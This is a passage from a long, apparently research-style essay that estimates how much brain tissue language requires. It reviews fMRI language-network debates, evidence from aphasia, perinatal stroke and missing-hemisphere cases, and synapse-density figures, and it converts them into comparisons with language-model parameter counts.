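
If we call a patch active when its average is above 1, only the language area counts, although every patch responded to every word. The other three patches' responses cancel out exactly. Even if those patches stayed at rest for unrelated words, their averages would still fall below the threshold. The leg area, for example, would average 0.67.

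Comparing words with each other gives the opposite result. If we subtract the responses to "lemon" from the responses to "kick", the leg area scores 3, the taste area scores −3 and the language area scores 0 because it responds equally to both words. This comparison finds tissue that responds to differences between words, whereas the localizer finds tissue that responds to what sentences have in common.

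Each side in this dispute thinks averaging has misled the other. Fedorenko's laboratory argues that averaging over people can make specialised tissue look general-purpose, while Aliko and colleagues argue that averaging over words can make widespread activity look local. Both effects are real, and both can occur in the same study.

Aliko and colleagues think the tissue that remains after averaging consists of hearing areas, which are active whenever someone speaks, and hubs, which coordinate unusually many other areas. They don't think it is a specialised language system.

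### Four tests of the hub theory

In the preprint's first study, Aliko and colleagues ran 85 meta-analyses on language topics, each pooling the results of many earlier experiments. The 45 that produced significant results all showed activity in roughly the same regions of the temporal lobes and the left frontal lobe. When the researchers compared experiments on verbs with experiments on nouns, they found activity far beyond those regions. Verbs produced more activity in areas for movement and for seeing motion, and nouns in areas for recognising objects.

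They also used 14,371 published studies to identify hubs, the parts of the brain most often active together with others. These hubs covered 34% of the language regions at the strictest threshold and 76% at the loosest, so the overlap depends a good deal on the threshold chosen.

In the second study, 86 people each watched one of ten films in the scanner. Words in general activated 4.6% of the brain, mainly in the upper and middle temporal lobes. The researchers then used ratings of how strongly each word evokes 11 kinds of bodily experience, such as taste, smell, vision and movements of the hands or legs. Activity followed at least one of these ratings in 36% of the rest of the brain, and differed between at least one pair of ratings in 67%.

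The 67% figure is the combined area of many small maps, each comparing two of eleven word ratings. There are 55 possible pairs, and the average comparison found a difference in only 4.3% of the brain outside the word regions. The combined area would probably grow if the researchers rated words for more qualities. It estimates how much tissue is sensitive to some difference between words over a whole film, which is much more than anyone needs to use to understand one sentence. The researchers also divide by a brain volume of about 1,370 cm³, which is too large to be grey matter alone, so we can't compare their percentages directly with the language network's share.

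The film study is also the main source of the claim about hubs. Two voxels are "connected" if their signals rise and fall together, and a hub is tissue with unusually many or unusually central connections. Over a whole film, 78% of the tissue that responded to words was a hub. When the film was divided into time windows, the word regions as a whole acted as a hub in only about 22% of them. In those windows, about 44% of the word regions' connections were with outlying tissue.

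The third study repeated the main analyses with 49 people who listened to an audiobook of *Le Petit Prince*, to check that the pictures in the films hadn't caused the earlier results. The results were similar, and the hubs connected with 38% of the rest of the brain. The claim that language hubs link to about 40% of the brain outside them rests on this figure and the earlier one. As the preprint words them, the two figures measure slightly different things, since one is a share of the hubs' connections and the other is a share of the brain.

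Aliko and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to look for linguistic information in the connections between the hubs and the outlying tissue. They used GPT-2's numerical representation of each word in its context to predict the activity of the hubs, the activity of the outlying tissue, and the strength of the connections, meaning how closely the signals of the two match. The connections were the easiest to predict, with a correlation of about 0.22, against 0.09 for the hubs and 0.07 for the outlying tissue. They conclude that linguistic information resides mostly in the connections. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and the signals of two areas that both follow a story will match more closely whenever the story engages both, even if the areas exchange nothing.

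Aliko and colleagues argue that the activity outside the language regions isn't just mental imagery that comes after understanding, because continuous film dialogue leaves no time for it. They also cite experiments in which sensory and movement areas responded within 50 to 150 milliseconds of the start of a word. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, volunteers practised sentences for 15 days, and the activity moved out of the language regions, mainly to a strip of cortex concerned with movement and touch and to structures below the cortex. This counts against the view that only the language network handles sentences, though people may no longer need to work out a sentence they know by heart.

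The fourth study measured electrical activity instead of blood flow. The researchers recorded from electrodes in the brains of ten epilepsy patients while the patients listened to stories. Each electrode picked up the combined activity of nearby neurons. From these recordings, the researchers could distinguish nouns from other words, and verbs from other words, at sites both inside and outside the usual language regions. This worked much better at the sites inside. By the effect size in the preprint, a random site inside would beat a random site outside about 93% of the time. The outside sites included the hippocampus and the amygdala, where Wolna and colleagues found language-selective tissue, so some of this evidence is compatible with a specialised network.

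All four studies share a problem. Aliko and colleagues identify "language regions" from pooled results rather than each person's own localizer. Their pooled map includes hearing areas, a patch for recognising written words and a frontal area that other studies associate with tasks and working memory in general. It isn't surprising that the map behaves like a mixture of hearing areas and hubs. The studies make a good case that many parts of the brain respond to particular kinds of words, but they don't show that the language areas identified in each person are hubs.

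### Nearly the whole brain responds to a simple task

In the invented example, a leg area that averaged 0.67 fell below the threshold. If such a response is real, enough data should reveal it. In 2012 Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues tested this with a task that has little to do with language. Three people each did the task 500 times, deciding whether they were seeing letters or numbers. *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, a project page from the US National Institute of Mental Health, reports that signal changes timed to the task appeared in over 95% of the brain.

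Some of the responses had shapes that a standard analysis would miss. In *Does Brain Scanning Show Just the Tip of the Iceberg?*, Neuroskeptic describes a visual area whose signal rose slightly at the start of the task, fell for the rest of it and spiked just after it ended. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues conclude that maps of brain activity look sparse because scans are noisy and analyses assume too rigid a response, rather than because the brain's functions are local. A French team led by Benjamin Thyreau got a similar result in a different way, with 1,326 people who watched videos of faces.

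Critics suggested that some of the weak signals come from heartbeats, head movements or blinks that coincide with the task. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports that the signal followed the task's rhythm in nearly all regions during every task, but not when the volunteers rested. This makes a constant artefact unlikely, but breathing or heart rate could still change in time with a task. The responses also extended to the white matter, where they can hardly reflect the kind of work that forecasters estimate by counting synapses.

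The language network would also measure more than 22 cm³ if volunteers read for longer. The weakest response a scan can detect shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a localizer with 500 blocks of sentences instead of 16 could detect a difference about 5.6 times smaller between the responses to sentences and nonwords. Nobody knows how large the network would get, but it probably wouldn't reach 95% of the brain, because sentences and nonwords both involve looking, staying alert and pressing a button, and comparing them cancels those shared responses.

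The same problem affects the large estimates. If we count any tissue that responds at all, we get nearly the whole brain for language, and also for telling letters from numbers. A measure that gives the same answer for both tasks can't tell us how much tissue either one needs. Counting tissue whose response reaches a fixed size, such as half the response of the core areas, would be better, because more data would make that count more accurate without steadily inflating it.

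### Is the localizer circular?

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper challenged the journal's 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues. Small and Skipper also worked on the hub studies. The three argue that the localizer is "tautological" because researchers define the language network as the tissue that responds more to connected language than to scrambled language, and then test whether the same tissue is selective for language.

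An area that prefers sentences to nonwords can still respond strongly to music or a memory task, so the test is not a tautology. An area that handled meaning of every kind, for example, might also respond strongly to a silent film. Three of the areas that Wolna and colleagues found failed the test. Measuring the response to sentences in data separate from those used to find the areas also avoids a simpler kind of circularity.

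A weaker version of the objection holds up. Belisle, Scott and Perrachione (2023), in *Language selectivity may be highly localized*, point out that localizer studies typically consider only the voxels that respond most, so they would never include tissue like the leg area in the example. The method can therefore show that some tissue is selective for language, but not that the rest of the brain does nothing for language.

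The letter also objects that the method averages over "tens of thousands" of voxels with different functions, which would exaggerate selectivity. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply alongside it, which Fedorenko (2025) summarised in posts on Bluesky. She says that the regions have tens of voxels each, and that individual voxels also respond consistently and strongly to language. Going by the volumes that Wolna and colleagues published, a core area has a few hundred voxels on the newer scanner setting. That is more than Fedorenko's figure but far below the critics' figure, which may include the much larger non-language networks used for comparison.

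Fedorenko agrees with the critics' main point, that many parts of the brain respond to language. She also accepts that many areas respond to particular meanings, citing Huth's map and recordings from single cells outside the language network. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes such cells in the left prefrontal cortex. They responded to specific word meanings, and their response to a word depended on the sentence around it. Fedorenko thinks the language network is different because only linguistic input drives it, even where its voxels prefer particular meanings.

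### Disagreements about facts and about the word "language"

Some of the remaining disagreements are factual. Drijvers and colleagues argue that the language areas may look specialised only because language uses them so often, and that they may do other work too. For the core areas, the evidence favours Fedorenko's view that they are specialised, because a general-purpose hub should respond strongly to arithmetic and computer code, and these areas don't.

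The two sides also disagree about whether the network is a stable unit. The critics say the network appears only when researchers average over many kinds of language. Shain and Fedorenko found nearly the same network in scans of people doing non-linguistic tasks, which is hard to explain if the network is an artefact of averaging over words. But their method combines data over long periods, so it can't rule out the claim by Aliko and colleagues that the active parts shift from moment to moment.

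Other disagreements are about what "language" means, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. Drijvers and colleagues think of language as something people do together, using gestures and faces as well as words, and they object that the localizer's stimuli scarcely resemble it. Fedorenko uses the word for something narrower. Linguists also disagree about the definition. Murphy (2026), in *Resurrections and Insurrections in the Neurobiology of Language*, reviews a book by the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok and finds that many of their disagreements depend on where they separate language from thought. If a species could combine ideas in complex ways but couldn't express them, Murphy would say it had language and Hickok wouldn't.

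The same brain scan can fit very different estimates of how much tissue language uses. Suppose the word "kick" reliably activates the part of the cortex that controls the legs. Drijvers and colleagues would count that tissue as part of the language system. Casto and colleagues would say that the language network had passed information to another system, which then built a fuller picture of the event. Whether someone could still understand "kick" if the leg area stopped working is a question of fact, but scans of healthy people can't answer it.

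## What brain damage and missing tissue show

Brain injuries can show which tissue a person can do without, at least once the rest of the brain has had time to adjust. When a person loses an ability along with a brain area, that area may have produced the ability or only connected other areas that did.

### Learning from strokes

Most of the evidence comes from strokes, in which a blocked or burst blood vessel kills part of the brain. Researchers outline the dead tissue on a scan, test the patient's language, and look for places where damage tends to accompany a particular difficulty. Strokes on the left are much worse for language than strokes on the right. In *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production*, 151 of 307 people with a left-sided stroke had trouble repeating speech, compared with 5 of 93 with a right-sided one.

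Stroke damage is hard to interpret because it follows blood vessels rather than the borders between language areas and their neighbours. The left middle cerebral artery supplies the frontal and temporal language areas but also much of the cortex around them, so a single blockage can harm several systems at once. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that patients have rarely had a localizer scan before their stroke. Without one, researchers can't tell whether an injury destroyed a language area or the area next to it. A large stroke also cuts the white matter underneath, which can disable an otherwise unharmed area. And if two neighbouring areas are nearly always damaged together, studying more patients won't separate their functions.

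These problems mostly affect claims about which area does what. They matter less for the rougher question of how much damage it takes to cause lasting aphasia. (Aphasia also can't settle the dispute about whether the language areas are hubs, since losing a hub would cut off the tissue it coordinates.)

### Who recovers

In *Aphasia Recovery After Stroke*, Wilson, Entrup and colleagues (2025) summarise their 2023 study for a general audience. They recruited 334 people with a new stroke in the left hemisphere and tested their speech and language within five days. Of these, 218 had aphasia. The other 116, about a third, did not, even though the left hemisphere is the usual side for language.

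The researchers retested the 218 patients after one month, three months and a year, when they could. Because strokes damage the brain in a limited number of patterns, they traced each injury by hand, sorted the patients into 13 groups with similar damage, and looked at how each group fared, instead of testing the brain point by point.

Most people recovered well. The researchers had expected this from earlier work for people whose damage was confined to the frontal lobe. They were more surprised that most people also did well when larger frontal injuries extended into the parietal or temporal lobes, or when they had fairly contained damage in the temporal or parietal lobes. Moderate or severe problems were common a year later only in people who had lost tissue throughout the territory of the middle cerebral artery, or over a large area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

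Fedorenko and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Lasting aphasia usually requires damage to several parts of the network and to the white matter beneath them. The language area toward the back of the temporal lobe seems to be the hardest to replace, and damage there causes more severe and longer-lasting difficulties. The frontal areas seem easier to do without, which fits poorly with the textbook view of Broca's area as the seat of speech.

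People who are said to have recovered well may still have lost some language ability. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, fewer than 24% of adults with aphasia recover fully within 18 months. *Subtle language deficits in WAB-recovered patients at 12 months after left-hemisphere stroke* describes lingering difficulties even in patients whose normal scores on the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard test, classed them as recovered. It draws on 67 people from a long-running programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital.

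### How much of the network is spare

If a person can lose part of the language network and talk normally three months later, the remaining tissue seems to be enough. This might suggest that the healthy network is bigger than it needs to be.

But patients can get better in more than one way. Tissue near a fresh stroke can stop working for a while without dying, so some early recovery is just that tissue working again, which isn't evidence of spare capacity. The surviving language areas may already have known how to do the lost area's job, which is what Fedorenko and colleagues mean by redundancy. Or other tissue may have learned the job after the stroke, in which case the capacity was spare only in the sense that it could be put to a new use. In one analysis of how patients spoke in context, damage outside the usual language regions mattered more over time for how ungrammatical their speech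 was, which hints at this last kind of recovery.

Wilson and colleagues found that language skills recovered at very different rates. They suggest that some skills are spread across many parts of the network, while others depend on a particular patch of cortex. If so, how much of the network is spare depends on the skill.

*A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production* describes a simulation in which an artificial neural network with two pathways, one for each hemisphere, learned to produce words. The left pathway had 60 processing units and the right had 30, which was also the fewest units with which one pathway could learn the task alone. The intact network therefore had three times the minimum, so counting its units would overestimate how many the task needs.

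The real language network may be like this, though we can't work out from a toy model whether the factor is one and a half, three or ten. The minimum of 30 units was also for a pathway that learned with 30 from the start. Taking 60 units away from a network that has already learned to use 90 is a harsher test, and strokes in adults are that kind of test. Recovery therefore gives some reason to think that the 22 cm³ of an average language network is more than language strictly needs, but it doesn't give us a good way to calculate how much more.

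### Thinking without much language

Some people lose most of their language but keep much of the rest of their thinking. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R. All three had extensive damage to the left frontal, temporal and parietal cortex that had occurred at least three years before the tests. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics.

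The men could still match most spoken words to pictures, but they had lost their grammar. In one test they heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. Half the sentences were in the passive, so assuming that the first noun performed the action would be right only half the time. None of the men did better than chance, and none could produce a new clause.

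They could do something similar with numbers. Subtraction is reversible like the lion sentence, because 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 use the same numbers in different roles. Brackets resemble one clause inside another. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6, so getting the right answer requires noticing the structure.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
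| Matching spoken words to pictures (66 items, guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Understanding spoken reversible sentences (100 items, guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition (20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Reversible subtraction (40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

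The men's bracket scores look mediocre, but only seven of their 52 errors came from ignoring the brackets and working left to right. They could also generate new answers without limit, an ability often considered the defining feature of grammar. When asked to keep producing larger numbers below a ceiling, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding decimal places.

Varley and colleagues think the men can't have been translating the sums into words, because S.A. and S.O. had trouble with number words. They are less certain what this means for grammar. Perhaps mathematics and language have separate machinery in adults, or perhaps they share some machinery and the strokes cut only language off from it. Language may also matter more while a child is learning mathematics. Even if a man can do arithmetic without the words he learned it in, someone who never had language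 might not be able to learn it.

Other patients fare worse. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could more or less add and subtract but was badly impaired at multiplication and division. That pattern makes sense if people store multiplication tables as strings of words. S.O.'s results point the same way, I think it is fair to say, 

because he got only 23 of 36 right on the seven, eight and nine times tables but 32 of 36 on the tables for 13, 15 and 18, which hardly anyone memorises.

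Larger samples also find a link. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* links trouble with exact arithmetic to damage in left frontal and temporal regions involved in language. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the severity of each person's aphasia, so aphasia and trouble with exact arithmetic tend to occur together. Either language helps most people calculate, or the same strokes damage neighbouring systems for both. Patients who lose both abilities fit either explanation, so Fedorenko and colleagues give more weight to the exceptions. Even one patient who loses only language shows that arithmetic can continue without it. I would qualify this, because S.A., S.O. and P.R. are only three people and kept some understanding of words.

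Understanding other people's minds can survive too. This is often tested with false-belief tasks, in which someone's belief is out of date, for example because an object was moved while they were out of the room. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes PH, the third reported patient to pass such tasks despite a severe loss of grammar. PH had trouble even with embedded clauses, as in "she thinks that the ball is in the box", which researchers have linked to how children learn about beliefs. PH still performed almost perfectly, including on a wordless task about what one person believes about another's belief. *Science without grammar* (Varley, 2009) examines scientific reasoning, such as testing and revising hypotheses and working out causes, in people with severe aphasia. Fedorenko and colleagues list general reasoning, music perception and social skills among the abilities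 that people can keep when the damage is mostly confined to the language areas.

They also report that healthy people's language areas respond when they judge the meaning of pictures, though less than when they process sentences. People with severe aphasia do the same task without difficulty, so the weak response is evidently not essential to it. A count of active tissue would still include the areas that respond.

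### Language on the other side of the brain

Adults who lose most of the left-hemisphere language network rarely recover language fully, but babies who lose the same tissue often develop language elsewhere in the brain. *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) studied 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a stroke around the time of birth, and compared them with 12 of their healthy siblings. Each stroke had destroyed at least a third of the cortex that the left middle cerebral artery supplies.

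In the scanner, the volunteers heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. For comparison, they heard the sentences played backwards. All the siblings used mainly the left hemisphere. Fourteen of the 15 people with strokes used mainly the right, in areas that mirror the usual ones. The exception had one of the two smallest strokes.

The stroke group's language was close to normal. On four language tests, the only significant difference was on the easiest, where the stroke group scored 98% and the siblings 99.7%. The two groups did equally well even on passives and on sentences with one clause inside another. The stroke group had mild difficulties outside language, such as slower processing and a slightly smaller short-term memory, and the researchers chose tests that wouldn't penalise them for these.

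The stroke group's language had moved to the right hemisphere, but it doesn't seem to take up much less tissue there than the siblings' does on the left. In the group maps, the siblings' significant frontal and temporal clusters on the left add up to about 27 cm³, and the stroke group's clusters on the right to about 34 cm³. These are averages over groups of different sizes, so the difference between them means little.

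Those areas of the right hemisphere normally do other work, including recognising emotion in a voice. Newport and colleagues tested this ability as well. The people with strokes identified happy, sad and angry voices about as accurately as their siblings. Language and emotion recognition used neighbouring areas of the right hemisphere with surprisingly little overlap, so one hemisphere can evidently support both.

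Even in a newborn, though, most of the cortex can't take on language. Some of the strokes seemed to leave enough healthy tissue on the left for part of the language network to develop there, yet the whole network usually developed on the right. Newport and colleagues conclude that only the frontal and temporal cortex of one side or the other can take on language.

Age also limits whether language can move to the right hemisphere. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists*, compared brain activity in 39 children and 14 young adults who were listening to sentences. Young children use the right hemisphere for language more than adults do, and the bias to the left grows until an injury can no longer reverse it. The perinatal study proposes that this early use of both hemispheres lets a baby recover. This pattern may last only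 for the first few years of life.

Newport and colleagues chose people with few other medical problems, and especially with little history of seizures, so their results show what is possible rather than typical. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that recovery from a stroke around birth is often poor, and most patients have lifelong disabilities of movement, thinking or behaviour. According to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*, children who have had such strokes often score lower on language tests for years, but much of the gap is due to epilepsy, and children without epilepsy have subtle difficulties or none. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children*, children whose language connections had shifted further to the right had better language.

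### A missing lobe and a missing hemisphere

In 2016 a woman known to researchers as EG wrote to a scientist at MIT to say that she had an interesting brain. She has no left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth, and she found out at 25, when doctors scanned her during treatment for depression. Her vocabulary is in the 98th percentile, although doctors have told her it shouldn't be above a fifth-grade level. She has an advanced professional degree and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Her only complaint about her language is her terrible spelling.

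In *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language* (2022), Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues scanned EG twice, three years apart. Her right hemisphere contains a complete language network, comparable to the left-hemisphere networks of 145 other people. Her left frontal lobe is intact, but it showed no response to language in either session. It responded normally to difficult arithmetic, as part of the multiple demand network.

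EG has healthy tissue where most people have frontal language areas, but that tissue does something else. Tuckute and colleagues infer that frontal language areas develop only if temporal language areas on the same side set them up. EG is one person, but the inference agrees with the stroke evidence that temporal areas are harder to replace, and with Newport and colleagues' finding that the whole network moved in the people they studied.

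Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language*, describe a more extreme case. C1, a 14-year-old girl when they scanned her, was born without the left hemisphere of the cerebrum and has no difficulty with language or thinking. Her cortex processes language entirely on the right, but both halves of her cerebellum respond to spoken stories. The right half of the cerebellum normally exchanges signals with the left half of the cortex, which she doesn't have, so its response to language must have developed without those signals.

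EG's cerebellum also responds to language on both sides. The response leans to the left more strongly than in 73 of 74 typical adults, and one area on the right is selective for language. Wang and colleagues caution that they have no evidence that these areas contribute to either person's language. They cite earlier findings that damage to the cerebellum is worse for language the earlier it happens, the opposite of the pattern in the cortex. A forecast that counts only cortex may therefore leave out something that matters, particularly for learning.

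C1 is the strongest evidence here about sufficiency. One hemisphere, together with the cerebellum and the rest of the brain, is enough to learn a language and use it normally. This sets a loose upper limit on the tissue required. It shows that language doesn't need the whole cerebrum, but not that a language network of 20 cm³ could work by itself, because C1's network still has the rest of a hemisphere around it, which provides memory, hearing and general knowledge.

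### Very small brains

Language can develop in a very small brain, though the brain's weight may not tell us the minimum that language needs. In *Biological Foundations of Language* (1967), excerpted in the blog post *LB 066-071* (2008), Eric Lenneberg discusses people with a rare inherited form of dwarfism. They have the proportions of ordinary adults but grow no taller than about three feet, and Lenneberg estimates that their brains weigh barely more than a newborn's. All 15 people described in the medical literature he drew on had learned to speak and understand at least the rudiments of language, and most had verbal skills at least as good as a normal five-year-old's.

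Under the microscope, their nerve cells seemed normal in size and spacing, so the brains probably had far fewer cells. Lenneberg concludes that the organisation of the brain matters more for language than its mass.

Modern work supports a weaker version of this. Doctors now recognise several conditions where Lenneberg saw one. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* gives a head circumference of 39 to 42 cm for adults with Seckel syndrome, named after the doctor whose cases Lenneberg used, against more than 52 cm for other adults. Volume increases with the cube of circumference, so such a head has about 42% to 53% of the volume of a 52 cm head of the same shape. That is small, but larger than "barely more than a newborn's" suggests. The diagnostic criteria include some intellectual disability. *Clinical Challenges in Diagnosing Primordial Dwarfism* reports that cognitive ability in the most common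 form of this kind of dwarfism ranges from borderline to moderate intellectual disability.

Head size predicts language poorly. *Two Novel Mutations (c.883-4_890del and c.1684C>G) of WDR62 Gene* describes a six-year-old girl with a head circumference of 43.5 cm, larger than that of an adult with Seckel syndrome. She had the language of a child of about three and a half and could hardly read. A five-year-old girl in *Whole Exome Sequencing Identifies Three Novel Mutations in the ASPM Gene* had a 41 cm head and couldn't speak properly. Both girls may have learned more since, but brains of similar size support different amounts of language. Genetic conditions like these change how the brain forms as well as its size. The five-year-old's scan showed severe underdevelopment of the cerebellum and of the fibres that connect the hemispheres.

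Lenneberg's cases therefore set another upper limit, since a brain of perhaps half the usual size, or less, is enough for the language of a five-year-old. They don't establish the minimum, because nobody knows how much of each brain was doing language. If the language network shrank in proportion to the head, it would measure about 9 to 12 cm³, which is no smaller than in some ordinary adults. If it kept its usual size and other areas shrank more, these people needed as much language tissue as anyone else. Even an exact figure for this group would be a minimum only for a five-year-old's language, and a five-year-old can hold a conversation but can't do most of what people ask of a language model.

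An adult with one of these conditions who speaks fluently could do the twelve-minute localizer in a scanner. That would at least show whether the language areas shrink along with the rest of the brain.

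## Converting brain tissue into synapses, parameters and computing operations

Brain scans measure the language network in cubic centimetres, while AI developers describe their models in parameters and FLOP/s. Comparing the two requires estimating how many synapses the tissue contains, and how many parameters and operations per second each synapse is equivalent to. Some of these estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so they can matter as much as the choice of which tissue to count.

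### Counting neurons

The usual total of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains are too few for such a precise average, and calculates that the data fit any average from 73 to 99 billion. The only comparable study Goriely found used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap between the two studies.

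Bigger brains don't reliably have more neurons. Among the five women, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while one weighing 1,386 grams had 62 billion. This makes it risky to estimate a person's neuron count from the volume of their brain tissue.

The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The figure is uncertain because the three studies the review lists gave averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and some people in each study had about twice as many neurons as others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a separate count of four Danish brains by a different method, which gave totals for the cerebrum towards the low end of the normal range.

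The language network has a much smaller share of the brain's neurons than of its volume, because so many of the neurons are in the cerebellum. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex. At that density, the network's 22.1 cm³ would contain about 350 million neurons, which is 2.2% of the neurons in the cortex but only 0.4% of those in the whole brain. By volume, the same tissue is about 2.3% of the grey matter.

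A density of 16,000 neurons per mm³ can't hold throughout the cortex if the cortex has 16 billion neurons. At that density they would fill 1,000 cm³, but Wolna and colleagues measured only 748 cm³ of grey matter in the average brain, including the cerebellum. Either neurons are more densely packed in other parts of the cortex, or 16 billion is too high.

### From volume to synapses

The best-known figure for synapse density comes from the same piece of tissue. Surgeons removed it from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a diseased area underneath. It came from the front part of the middle temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain where Wolna and colleagues found language-selective tissue. The sample is therefore highly relevant to the language network, but it comes from only one person, and epilepsy or its treatment may have affected it.

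Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut a sample of human cortex into 5,019 slices and photographed each one with an electron microscope (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*). Software found 149.9 million synapses in the sample's 1.05 cubic millimetres (mm³). The researchers checked a selection of nerve fibres by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. About 3% of the synapses it reported weren't real. Allowing for errors, they estimate that the sample has 152.8 million synapses, or about 146 million per mm³. The error rates seem to call for a larger correction, to perhaps 175 million in the sample, but most people use the round figure of 150 million per mm³.

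There are 1,000 mm³ in a cubic centimetre, so the language network has 22,100 mm³ × 150 million, or about 3.3 trillion synapses.

Other laboratories report much higher densities. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* counts 1,345 synapses in 2,585 cubic micrometres, or 520 million per mm³, in the outermost layer of the entorhinal cortex, which connects the rest of the cortex with the hippocampus. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* reports the equivalent of 330 to 470 million per mm³ in the cortex's third layer, in three brains that contained small deposits called corpora amylacea.

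The entorhinal count left out cell bodies and blood vessels, which contain few or no synapses, and this must explain part of the difference. It could explain all of it only if cell bodies and blood vessels filled about 70% of the cortex, and they fill far less. The entorhinal tissue blocks were also tiny, each less than a millionth of a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues' software may also have missed more synapses than they think.

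*Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1* collects synapse densities for the human temporal cortex that range from 2.4 million per mm³ in layer 4 to 526 million in layer 1. A 200-fold difference between layers is hard to believe, especially since the entorhinal study found none. The paper lists differences in counting methods among the possible causes. It seems reasonable to treat 150 million per mm³ as a low estimate and 500 million as a high one.

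| Tissue | Volume | Synapses at 150 million per mm³ | Synapses at 500 million per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average language network | 22.1 cm³ | 3.3 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Five core left-hemisphere areas | 15.2 cm³ | 2.3 trillion | 7.6 trillion |
| Network one standard deviation below average | 9.3 cm³ | 1.4 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Network one standard deviation above average | 34.9 cm³ | 5.2 trillion | 17 trillion |
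| Average network before stretching to the template | About 17.5 cm³ | 2.6 trillion | 8.8 trillion |

The uncertainty about density is therefore nearly as large as the difference between a person with a small network and a person with a large one.

The synapse density matters much less if we only want to know the language network's share of the brain's synapses. At 150 million per mm³, 748 cm³ of grey matter would hold about 112 trillion synapses, and the network's share would be 2.3%, the same as its share of the volume. Tripling the density would triple both counts without changing the share. Taking the two counts from different sources can give a misleading share. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain. Dividing the network's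 3.3 trillion by the top of that range gives 0.3%, but only because the top of the range is based on far more synapses per neuron or per cubic millimetre than the 3.3 trillion is.

### Compared with the size of language models

The average language network has about six times as many synapses as PaLM has parameters. Millidge estimated that the two were about equal, mostly because he assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron. The temporal cortex sample has 150 million synapses for 16,000 neurons, or about 9,400 each. The amount of tissue explains little of the difference, since Millidge's estimate implies 400 to 700 million neurons, more than the 350 million estimated above.

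Newer models complicate the comparison because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In a "mixture of experts", the parameters in much of the model are divided into many groups, and a small part of the model selects a few groups for each token. Developers can then add parameters without increasing the computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, are open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with this design. Both have far more parameters than they use for any one token.

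| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Language network's synapses per parameter (3.3 trillion in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios are easy to update for newer models, since each trillion parameters equals about 30% of the average network's synapse count. For someone whose network is one standard deviation below average, Kimi K2 has about 70% as many parameters as the network has synapses.

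A model's total number of parameters is the better match for the number of synapses, because both limit how much a system can store. The number of parameters used per token is closer to the number of synapses that carry a signal while a person says a word. The brain, like the model, leaves most of its connections idle at any given moment. If neurons in the language network fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, the range Carlsmith uses for the whole brain, then signals cross synapses roughly 0.13 to 1.3 trillion times during a word that takes 0.4 seconds. That is at least four times the number of parameters that Kimi K2 uses for a token.

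### Why a synapse isn't a parameter

Synapses are less precise than parameters. Developers usually train language models with parameters of about 16 bits, and often compress them to 8 or 4 bits afterwards. Carlsmith collects estimates for synapses that include at least 4.7 bits, a few bits, about one bit and, at the lowest, a quarter of a bit. Some researchers think a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

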